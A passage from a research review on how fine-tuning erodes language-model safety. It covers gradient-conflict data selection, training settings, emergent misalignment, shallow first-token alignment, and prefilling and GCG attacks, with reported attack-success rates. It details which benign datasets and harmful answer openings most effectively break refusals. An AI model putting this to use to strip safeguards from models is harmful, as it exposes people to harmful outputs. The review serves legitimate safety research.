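Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the analysis with models trained only on safe answers, and again with models trained for safety using DPO, and got the same results. This makes it harder to argue that the subspaces weren't specific enough.

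Some evidence suggests that refreshing helps. When Sun and colleagues computed their capability subspace only once, it gave two abilities almost no protection, and NeuronGuard did much worse with a fixed set of neurons. Springer and colleagues also exempt continually updated projections from their theorem on drift. None of the papers in this group tests the question directly by comparing fixed and refreshed versions of the same safety projection on the same harmful data.

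A fixed constraint can also work if it comes from something other than the weights. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) presents GuardSpace, which restricts updates so that they can't alter the model's safe outputs on a set of harmful prompts. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, 3.6% of answers were unsafe with GuardSpace, compared with 14.4% with AsFT, and accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 26.0%. Like the null-space method that Niu and colleagues used to protect capability, GuardSpace specifies which outputs must not change rather than relying on an estimate of which weight directions encode safety.

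Further findings suggest that guarding the safety directions is not enough. The models that Wang and colleagues tracked drifted along "danger" directions during harmless fine-tuning, but their position along the safety directions stayed the same. A projection that blocked only movement along the safety directions would therefore have had no effect, but a recomputed safety gradient might still have detected the problem, because it responds to any change that makes refusals less likely.

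*Safety Anchor* points out that large models have many ways to produce the same output, so training on harmful data can get around restrictions on the internal weights. Its defence constrains the last step of the model's computation instead.

### Better training settings as a rival

A simpler explanation for lost safety is poorly chosen training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches averaged before each update, and the number of epochs. Tuning these settings reduced attack success from 15.96% to 4.62% without adding safety data or modifying the gradients.

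A model trained with smaller steps might stay safe only because it learned less, so they trained the slower runs for longer and checked answer quality on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following. In one comparison, a lower learning rate cut attack success from 15.56% to 8.56% with similar or better answer quality. They suggest that small batches and high learning rates push the model out of a "safety basin", a region of parameter space in which it keeps refusing. This is consistent with the Taylor expansion, whose quadratic term can raise the safety loss even when the gradients don't conflict.

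Kim and colleagues got attack success down to about 2.7% by keeping a running average of the weights, which starts at the original model and follows the trained one slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta.$$

The averaged model becomes the final model. A $\beta$ close to 1 keeps it near its starting point and smooths out noise from individual steps. Like AsFT's penalty and SafeGrad's KL loss, averaging limits how far the model moves from the original, and the successful defences may have this limit in common.

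These experiments used only harmless data, and they don't explain SafeGrad's results. A model trained on 25% harmful examples is learning to comply with harmful requests, and better settings would help it learn that too. The two lines of work therefore mostly address different questions. The projection results are best for poisoned data, where conflict is almost guaranteed. The outcome is harder to predict for harmless data, and *AsFT* reports only a small difference there. Plain fine-tuning on clean AG News data left 2.4% unsafe answers, compared with 1.6% for AsFT.

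A fair comparison still needs a well-tuned baseline, and the main results for SafeGrad, NeuronGuard and AsFT all lack one. SafeGrad and NeuronGuard each used a single learning rate throughout. AsFT varied the learning rate for its own method and for two defences that rely on safety data, and those two worked only within a narrow range. This is evidence that AsFT is easier to use, but it doesn't show how safe plain fine-tuning would be at its best learning rate.

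AsFT and Kim and colleagues both tested Llama-2-7B-Chat. AsFT's default learning rate of 0.00005 is the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on that model, and its batch size of 8 is half their smallest. LoRA usually tolerates higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the settings aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the baseline was strong.

The gap is common in safety research. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings and have generally not explored the learning rate or the optimizer. Automated judges can also rate the same answer differently. A harmful score of 4% in one paper and 3% in another is therefore weak evidence that the second defence is better.

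Kim and colleagues' results also show a limit to using conflict scores for prediction. Their Dolly runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat all started from the same weights and used the same data, so the expected cosine between the safety and task gradients was identical before training. But attack success ranged from under 5% to about 16% or more, depending on the training settings. A score computed before training could therefore at best rank datasets for a given training recipe.

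The choice of fine-tuning data makes a large difference. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, left attack success at 0.0% and produced better answers than fine-tuning on Dolly. Kim and colleagues compared each dataset with a set of safety examples on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. ORCA scored highest, but its score was only 0.013, which they consider too low to explain why fine-tuning on it didn't weaken safety.

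## Do conflicting training examples explain lost safety?

Some harmless datasets, such as Dolly and ORCA, weaken safety far more than others. Small samples from a single dataset also differ greatly in how much they weaken it. If the most damaging examples are those whose gradients oppose safety training, a developer could find them beforehand and leave them out.

The best-known evidence comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, tested it on 520 harmful prompts, and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers. Attack success was 13.0% after training on random examples and 71.0% after training on the 100 that most resembled harmful data. The second figure was higher than the 65.8% they got with 100 openly harmful examples.

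Later papers, including *Follow the Gradient*, cite the figure of over 70% as a result about gradients, but it came from selecting examples by comparing the model's internal representations. Selecting by gradient gave 66.5%. On Dolly, gradient selection led to higher attack success (53.3%) than representation selection (31.8%) or random selection (8.2%).

The gradient score measures how much more an example's gradient agrees with the gradient for harmful answers than with the gradient for safe answers to the same prompts. To first order, training on a high-scoring example favours harmful answers over safe ones. Such an example therefore conflicts with the kind of contrastive safety loss that Wu et al. used. He et al. also tried a version of the score that ignores the safe answers.

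| Ranking | Dataset | Highest-ranked 100 | Random 100 | Lowest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Alpaca | 46.6% | 13.0% | 53.1% |
| Two-sided | Alpaca | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| One-sided | Dolly | 4.9% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| Two-sided | Dolly | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| Two-sided | GSM8K | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |

The one-sided ranking's lowest-ranked examples did more damage than its highest-ranked ones on both datasets. Suppose the gradient for harmful answers is (1, 1) and the gradient for safe answers is (1, −1). An example with gradient (−2, 1) has inner products of −1 with the harmful gradient and −3 with the safe one, so a step on it raises the loss on safe answers three times as much as the loss on harmful ones. A step on the opposite example, (2, −1), lowers the loss on safe answers three times as much as the loss on harmful ones. Yet the second example ranks as more dangerous,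 because its inner product with the harmful gradient is +1 rather than −1.

The two-sided ranking put both ends in the right order, but it picked up answer format as well as conflict. Many of the selected examples had similar formats. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers of random examples in one of those formats, attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. A developer could check for format without computing any gradients.

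### Training on low-conflict examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tests whether a model stays safe when the fine-tuning data contain little conflict. The experimenters used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two copies of it, one given extra refusal training on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, was 6.2% for the original and zero for both copies. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 Alpaca examples.

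They ranked the examples in two ways. One ranking uses the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient for harmful answers. The other comes from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and combines the length of an example's gradient with the length of its answer.

| Starting model | Random 100 | Lowest cosine with harmful gradient | Lowest Guan score |
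|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-cosine examples instead of random ones reduced attack success in all three models, by as much as 28.8 points, but every model still answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Choosing examples with a low Guan score reduced attack success in two models and increased it in the third. The paper concludes that conflict affects the severity of the damage but is not necessary for it. Elsewhere it calls the damage from high-conflict, low-conflict and random sets comparable, which the 28.8-point difference contradicts. It gives no figures for the high-conflict sets.

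Even the more careful conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the experiment didn't use the two-sided ranking that worked for He and colleagues. The first ranking it used is their one-sided ranking, which had failed. In their tests on Llama-2, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples on the one-sided ranking gave an attack success of 53.1%, almost the same as the 52.7% to 54.6% here, while those on the two-sided ranking gave 3.8%. The other ranking, the Guan score, doesn't measure direction. The experiment therefore shows that using either of these rankings to avoid examples leaves most of the danger in place, but not that examples with low two-sided conflict would do the same.

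Wang and colleagues tried the two-sided ranking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using LoRA and 1,000 examples per set. Attack success after training on the lowest-ranked set was 16.9% for Dolly and 26.7% for Alpaca. This makes it more plausible that safety can fail without much conflict, although the damage was much smaller.

### Why random examples did so much more damage in one study

Fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples raised attack success to 13.0% in He and colleagues' experiment and to 76.2% in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The two experiments used different models, harmful prompts and judges. The training settings can't explain the gap, because both teams fine-tuned all parameters on 100 examples for five epochs, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

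The choice of model explains part of the gap. With their own prompts and judge, He and colleagues measured 25.9% on Llama-3-8B and 34.2% on Gemma-7B after fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples. Gemma was trained at a lower learning rate, so its settings don't explain its worse result. Guan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI and found that its average harmfulness on a five-point scale was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 after fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples. Switching to the HEx-PHI prompts is therefore not enough to make random examples look dangerous, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety seems unusually hard to disturb.

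The judges differ in strictness. He and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness rating, and gave vague or repetitive answers a lower rating. The GPT-4o mini judge in *When Safety Routing Breaks* sorted answers into safe and unsafe. Strictness can change the results a lot. After training on gradient-selected Alpaca examples, He and colleagues' judge counted 66.5% of answers as successful attacks, while a search for missing refusal phrases counted 95.8%. After training on random examples, however, the two counts were 13.0% and 18.7%, so a looser judge alone would not bring Llama-2 close to 76%. For Llama-3.1, nobody has separated the effect of the model from that of the judge.

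Whether the experimenters used LoRA made a larger difference than any choice of examples.

| Training in *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |

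Full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities. Training on 100 examples, which takes only 25 updates, lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its score above chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely better than guessing. Training that does this much damage would probably weaken refusals whatever the examples, which fits Kim and colleagues' results on training settings. It also leaves little room for conflict to raise attack success further, since random examples alone can push it above 80%.

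### A route from recognizing harm to refusing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes an explanation for lost safety other than gradient conflict. A model learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, and safety training adds a route from recognition to refusal. This route depends on a few parameter directions near the model's output. Fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the route, so the model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer refuses it.

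The first evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, estimated once from the gradients of 100 refusals and again, for comparison, from the gradients of 100 answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. Refusals therefore depend more on a single direction in each weight matrix. Part of this difference may come from wording, because refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do. A set of harmless answers with equally repetitive wording would be a better comparison.

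Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then increased the largest refusal eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, while the matching value for science answers rose only 1.2-fold. The paper interprets this "re-sharpening" as the disruption of the route, but it could equally be a symptom. This version of the Fisher matrix averages squared gradients on refusals, and those gradients grow whenever refusals become less likely. In a simple classifier, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, so a fall in $p$ from 0.90 to 0.67 would multiply the squared gradient by about 11.

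By the quadratic formula, the hundredfold drop in these eigenvalues during safety training should make refusals less sensitive to a small step. The re-sharpening could explain the collapse if it came first, but the experimenters measured it only after the model had stopped refusing. Computing the eigenvalues after each of the 25 updates would show whether they rise before attack success does.

The second line of evidence is activation patching, which copies internal values from one model into another to see which values control the output. The experimenters copied the state after a given layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, and measured the margin by which refusal words scored higher than compliant ones. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the safe model made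 the safe model favour compliance.

This result is close to guaranteed. After the final layer, only a normalization and one matrix multiplication remain before the word scores, so copying the final state copies almost the whole output. The 3.1% shortfall presumably reflects small differences in those steps. Patching earlier layers is more informative, and the paper reports that the effect of patching grew with depth. That supports a role for the later layers, but not the claim that the final layer is the main cause.

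Recovery is better evidence that a model's safety knowledge survives harmful fine-tuning effects. After training on 100 harmless examples had weakened safety, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Relearning from scratch would presumably take more. But attack success can also fall to zero because a model refuses too much, and the accuracy tests that the paper reports after recovery might not reveal this.

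Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *DataShield*. They tracked two directions in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one separating harmful from harmless prompts and one separating compliant answers from refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the model's activations on harmful prompts far towards compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable. Their method scores training examples by how far they shift the model towards compliance, as an alternative to gradient scores.

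The routing account is compatible with gradient conflict because it describes which part of the model fails, not why. Gradient conflict and curvature are two reasons an update might damage that part.

### Filtering a full post-training dataset

*Follow the Gradient* applied gradient scores to all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public dataset for turning pretrained models into assistants. Its six researchers all list an affiliation with DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works. They have released the filtered dataset.

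They made the computation affordable in two ways. They computed gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compressed each layer's gradient to the product of two short vectors, $uv^\top$. The inner product of two compressed gradients is then

$$\langle uv^\top, u'v'^\top\rangle = (u\cdot u')(v\cdot v'),$$

which needs only 64 stored numbers per layer. Scoring the dataset against 43,469 unsafe answers took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The team removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe answers, trained other models on the rest, and attacked them with GCG, the disruptive-string attack used to test NeuronGuard. The table gives attack success.

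| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | AI judge's worst 20% removed | He and colleagues' ranking | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. In absolute terms, the reduction was 10.7 percentage points on Qwen, 7.7 on Llama-3.2 and 7.0 on OLMo. The filter also reduced the success of ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, by 3.0 to 6.7 points on the three small models. Capability scores mostly stayed close to those from training on the full dataset. The results are good evidence that this kind of filtering helps, because they are averages of three training runs and the filter was better than random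 removal on every model.

These results are weaker evidence that conflicting examples cause safety forgetting. The paper doesn't report attack success before training, so we can't tell how much training on the full dataset reduced safety, if at all. Tulu 3 also contains safety training data. The filter deleted about 40% of the examples in two subsets devoted to harmful requests, twice the overall rate, and at least one deleted example was itself a refusal. So the score seems to depend partly on an example's topic, not only on whether training on it would weaken refusals.

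The score also seems to identify only the worst examples reliably. On Llama-3.2-1B, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the team removed up to 20% of the examples, but removing 40% raised it to 39.0%, slightly higher than with nothing removed. The researchers suggest that the larger cut deleted examples that support safety.

The new filter beat the ranking from He and colleagues, which is surprising because it measures similarity to unsafe answers but not to safe ones. In He and colleagues' tests, that design ranked examples in the wrong order. The new filter also compares examples with clusters of unsafe answers instead of a single average, which might matter more than leaving out safe answers. The team didn't test a version of its score with safe answers added.

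### Tracing insecure code to harmful answers

The same paper applies its gradient score to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. The team collected harmful answers from two models misaligned in this way, then measured how similar the gradients of those answers were to the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

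The result is an AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, so on Mistral the gradients clearly linked the insecure code to the harmful answers.

But like the Overlap Score, this measure worked best after training had already made the models less safe. Both the harmful answers and the gradients came from models that had become misaligned. When the team computed the gradients on the original models, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, where secure code looked slightly more suspicious than insecure code.

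Even the after-the-fact result may partly reflect which examples the models had already seen. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and a model's gradients change on text it has learned. A control model trained on the secure code would show how much this matters. The link also depended on the model. Using Mistral's harmful answers with Qwen's gradients gave an AUC of 0.247, which means that secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

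### Gradient length as a predictor

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses only the length of each gradient, not its direction. The researchers ranked 15,000 harmless Dolly examples by gradient length and trained on sets of 3,000.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
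| Gradients of about median length | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Attack success rose with gradient length in both models. In a longer experiment with four tasks in a row, examples with the shortest gradients preserved safety best, with an average attack success of 8.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 10.2% for examples with medium gradients and 31.1% for random examples. However, the model learned the tasks slightly less well from them. These effects are large for a selection method that uses no safety data or harmful examples.

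The curvature term in the Taylor expansion is one reason to expect this, because it grows with the square of the gradient's length even if every cosine is zero. The gradients' direction added little here. Long gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained model than medium ones did, and only in some parameters of the last layer.

Gradient length is also tied to answer length. The paper describes its high-gradient examples as mostly tasks with short answers, where the expected reply is much shorter than the model would normally write. Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues all found that raw gradient scores favour short answers. The filter would need to outperform one based on word count to show that the gradient matters.

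The paper argues that the particular training examples matter, not just the size of the steps. Its evidence is that gradient clipping, which caps the length of each batch's gradient, reduced average attack success on Qwen only from 36.7% to 31.2%. But the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling largely undoes clipping if every batch's gradient shrinks by the same factor. A lower learning rate would have been a better test of whether step size explains the lost safety.

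### Accumulated drift, and a direct comparison of scores

Wang and colleagues start from the danger direction along which harmless fine-tuning moves a model's parameters. They score an example by how far one update on it would move the parameters along that direction, minus how far it would move them along a safety direction. This resembles the two-sided score of He and colleagues, but its reference directions are the total weight changes from whole training runs instead of gradients at a single point, which makes them less noisy and includes the effects of curvature during training.

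The drift score roughly measures whether harmful training or safety training raises the probability of an example's answer more. Moving the parameters from $\theta$ to those of another model, $\theta'$, changes the loss on an example $z$ by about $g_z\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$. An update on $z$ moves along $-g_z$, so its projection onto $\theta'-\theta$ is large when the other model gives the answer a much higher probability than the current model does. One could try to make this comparison from the two models' losses, without any gradients.

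Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these predictors. For each score, they ranked Dolly and Alpaca examples and formed five sets of 1,000, from the highest risk to the lowest. They fine-tuned three models on each set with LoRA. Besides the scores from He and colleagues and from Guan and colleagues, they tested LARF, which compares internal representations at safety-sensitive layers, and a reward model that rates the safety of the text directly. The gap in the table is attack success after fine-tuning on the highest-risk set minus that after fine-tuning on the lowest-risk set, averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

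| Score | Average gap | All five sets in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, danger direction from BeaverTails | 55.3 points | 5 of 6 |
| Drift, danger direction from Aegis | 44.5 points | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | 43.8 points | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | 33.8 points | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues, gradients | 6.7 points | 1 of 6 |
| Guan and colleagues | 6.5 points | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues, representations | 0.6 points | 0 of 6 |

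A random ranking would order five sets correctly once in 120 attempts, so the drift score's ten correct rankings out of twelve are strong evidence that it can rank risk. The conflict score from He and colleagues did poorly even on Llama-2 and Alpaca, the model and dataset used for their original result. Attack success was 5.3% after training on its highest-risk set and 6.0% after training on its lowest-risk set.

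The reward model uses only the text, yet it separated the extreme sets almost as well as the weaker version of the drift score and far better than gradient conflict, though it ordered the sets in between poorly. A conflict score is worth the extra computation only if it finds the worst examples better than the reward model does.

Wang and colleagues compute the drift score from parameter states at which safety changes quickly, including a checkpoint saved partway through fine-tuning. Such states would be hard to obtain before a new kind of training. With less sensitive states, the gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly fell from 68.7 points to 37.3. However, the scores transferred between models. Rankings computed on Qwen3-8B put all five sets in the right order on the 32-billion-parameter version, where attack success ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%. A developer might therefore need to do the demanding work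 only once.

Other comparisons give mixed results for the older scores. Guan and colleagues found that their score and He and colleagues' score were about equally good at finding damaging examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and both were far better than chance. In *Follow the Gradient*, filtering by He and colleagues' ranking was only slightly better than random removal on three models and slightly worse on OLMo. The successes came from full fine-tuning on the 100 most extreme examples, while both weaker results came from much larger sets. Conflict may be useful for finding a few extreme examples but not for ranking the rest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compares its filter with random selection and other training methods, but not with any of these scores.

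### Similarity between safety data and task data

How much a dataset weakens safety may also depend on the safety data that came before it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tests this by varying the safety data and keeping the later task fixed. The experimenters trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They chose safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later task, as measured by the model's internal representations. After training on the later task, models given similar safety examples were more harmful than those given dissimilar ones, by up to 10.33 points.

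The experimenters suggest that safety training on a narrow range of examples produces refusals that later training on similar data can easily overwrite. Kim and colleagues' result for ORCA, the dataset most similar to their safety examples, is weak evidence against this. The effect of similarity is also small compared with that of training settings. It is still useful in practice because a developer who knows the later task can take it into account before safety training begins.

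The same paper compares two ways of choosing harmless fine-tuning examples. The ranking from He and colleagues selects those most similar to harmful data. The other method groups examples by their similarity to one another, without using harmful data. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from one such group raised its harmfulness score from zero to 56.3% with Alpaca examples and 68.7% with Dolly examples. The 100 examples most similar to harmful data raised it to 40.7% and 52.3%.

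Similar gradients add up instead of cancelling. If 100 gradients of length 1 are mutually perpendicular, their sum has length 10. If each pair has a cosine of 0.1, the sum has length 33, and the damage from curvature is about 11 times as large. This can happen even if none of the gradients conflicts with the safety gradient, and scoring each example separately would not reveal the danger.

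## Why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens

Adding up gradients across an answer's tokens can also hide the fact that safety training mainly changes the first few. In the main explanations for this shallow alignment, the safety gradient is too small at later tokens rather than opposed to another gradient.

### How far into an answer the change reaches

In 2024, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then fed the answers token by token to an aligned model and its unaligned base version. At each position, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those first tokens, the aligned model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base model did.

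The refusals were also very uniform, with Llama-2-7B-Chat beginning 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base version of Gemma-7B to begin with an apology and "I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%, much like the Llama-2 result. Since base models can already continue a refusal from its opening words, safety training only has to make them produce those words.

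If a model doesn't begin its answer with a refusal, little else stops it from complying with a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its answer already opened with five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% of the time when it opened with 40.

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens because of the data it uses. Human writers don't produce examples that begin by complying and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

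To supply the missing examples, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases the answer began with 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text before turning into a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell to 2.8% when the answer started with five harmful tokens and to 4.5% when it started with 40. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

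A later experiment in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) controls for the possibility that any extra refusal training might have helped. It compared training on ordinary refusals with training on recovery, using the same 256 requests. When the answer opened with 25 harmful tokens, attack success was 75.3% after training on ordinary refusals and 3.8% after training on recovery, so the recovery examples account for the difference.

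### The first tokens in later fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also measured gradient length by token position, during later fine-tuning of the aligned model rather than during safety training. With 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and six updates raised attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data gave a similar pattern. The aligned model was likely to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while the new examples went straight to the answer, so the model gave their first tokens low probability, which produced large gradients.

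Qi and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which is much stronger at the first five tokens than at later ones. The penalty resembles SafeGrad's KL safety loss but applies to the user's own data. They combined it with warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps. The table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard, warm-up | Penalty | Penalty, warm-up |
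|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SamSum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The penalty made a big difference on harmful data, but on harmless data, warm-up alone did almost as well as warm-up and the penalty together. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about training settings and weakens the case that harmless fine-tuning needs special protection for early tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead constrains particular safety-related tokens, which it finds by comparing the probabilities the aligned and base models give them.

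### Newer models

Newer open models show the same weakness, often more severely. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models harmful requests with the start of a compliant answer already filled in. The attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, 85.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 96.1% on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chat model's KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the first token positions to about 0.5 at later ones.

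The start of the output seems to matter in reasoning models too. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports strong safety results from training the embedding of a single token and placing that token at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins to reason.

Bach and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Repeating the KL measurement on a leading closed model would require its base version, which outside researchers rarely have.

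### Why confident predictions produce small gradients

Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from how a language model computes its loss. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The training loss at one position is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token $y$. Its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $p_y - 1$.

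Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.9, so training raises the logit. Once the refusal has begun, the model gives the next correct token a probability of 0.99, and the gradient is −0.01, which is 90 times smaller. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, one gradient step on the logits with a learning rate of 1 raises the first probability from 0.1 to about 0.40 and the second from 0.99 to 0.9902.

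The underlying tendency is for the model to continue an answer in the way it began, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Formally, they assume that after some position $t_c$ the base model gives every next token in the training answer a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. They derive two propositions from this assumption.

The first concerns the probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, changing the logits slightly hardly changes any probability. The matrix $A$ of these sensitivities satisfies $\|A\|^2 < 2\varepsilon$, where $\|A\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, the chain rule gives

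$$\|\nabla_\theta p\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The second proposition applies this to the training losses. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of $-\log p_y$ is $-\nabla_\theta p_y / p_y$, which is close to $-\nabla_\theta p_y$ when $p_y$ is close to 1. Each late token therefore contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$. DPO compares the log-probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer, and the same bound applies to the late tokens of both. Most of the gradient then comes from the first $t_c$ tokens.

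At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is about $0.14C$, but the direct calculation gives at most $0.014C$ because the logit gradient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ rather than its square root. Under the assumption, the effect is therefore stronger than the propositions imply.

A theorem extends the argument from one update to many, provided that training moves the parameters only a short distance in total. A distance short enough to guarantee that late predictions change by less than 0.01 also keeps every early probability from changing by more than about 0.07, unless early logits respond more strongly to the parameters than late ones do. Turning a compliant model into one that refuses requires a much larger change in the first token's probabilities.

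### Measured probabilities are much lower

The bigger problem is the propositions' assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give to the tokens of refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at only about 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the propositions limit each late token's contribution to $2C$. A token can contribute at most about $1.41C$ whatever its probability, so the limit rules out nothing at the measured value.

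An average probability of 0.5 means an average logit gradient of −0.5, however the individual probabilities are spread. The gradient at an early token can't exceed 1 in size, so the gradients at late tokens are on average at least half as large. There are also far more late tokens. In a refusal of 325 tokens, the sizes of the last 320 logit gradients would add up to 160, compared with at most 5 for the first five. The late gradients may partly cancel, but they are not negligible.

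Lyu and colleagues reasonably reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because many different words could continue the same refusal. But the loss depends only on the probability of the exact word in the example, not its equivalents. Gradients from late tokens in refusal training may therefore be large and mostly affect wording. The part that affects the choice between refusing and complying seems to be small.

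Qi and colleagues pointed out that supervised refusal training also has a simpler limitation. If the training data contains no responses with harmful openings, it provides no gradient for recovering from such an opening, however confident the model is. The confidence argument matters more for DPO, which does train on harmful answers.

### Recovery from the middle of an answer

The experiments in the same paper test recovery and don't measure gradients. Lyu and colleagues compared further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals, on recovery from a harmful opening, and on recovery from harmful text partway through a refusal. For the third, they tried 32 positions per example and trained on the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text. The table shows attack success with 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

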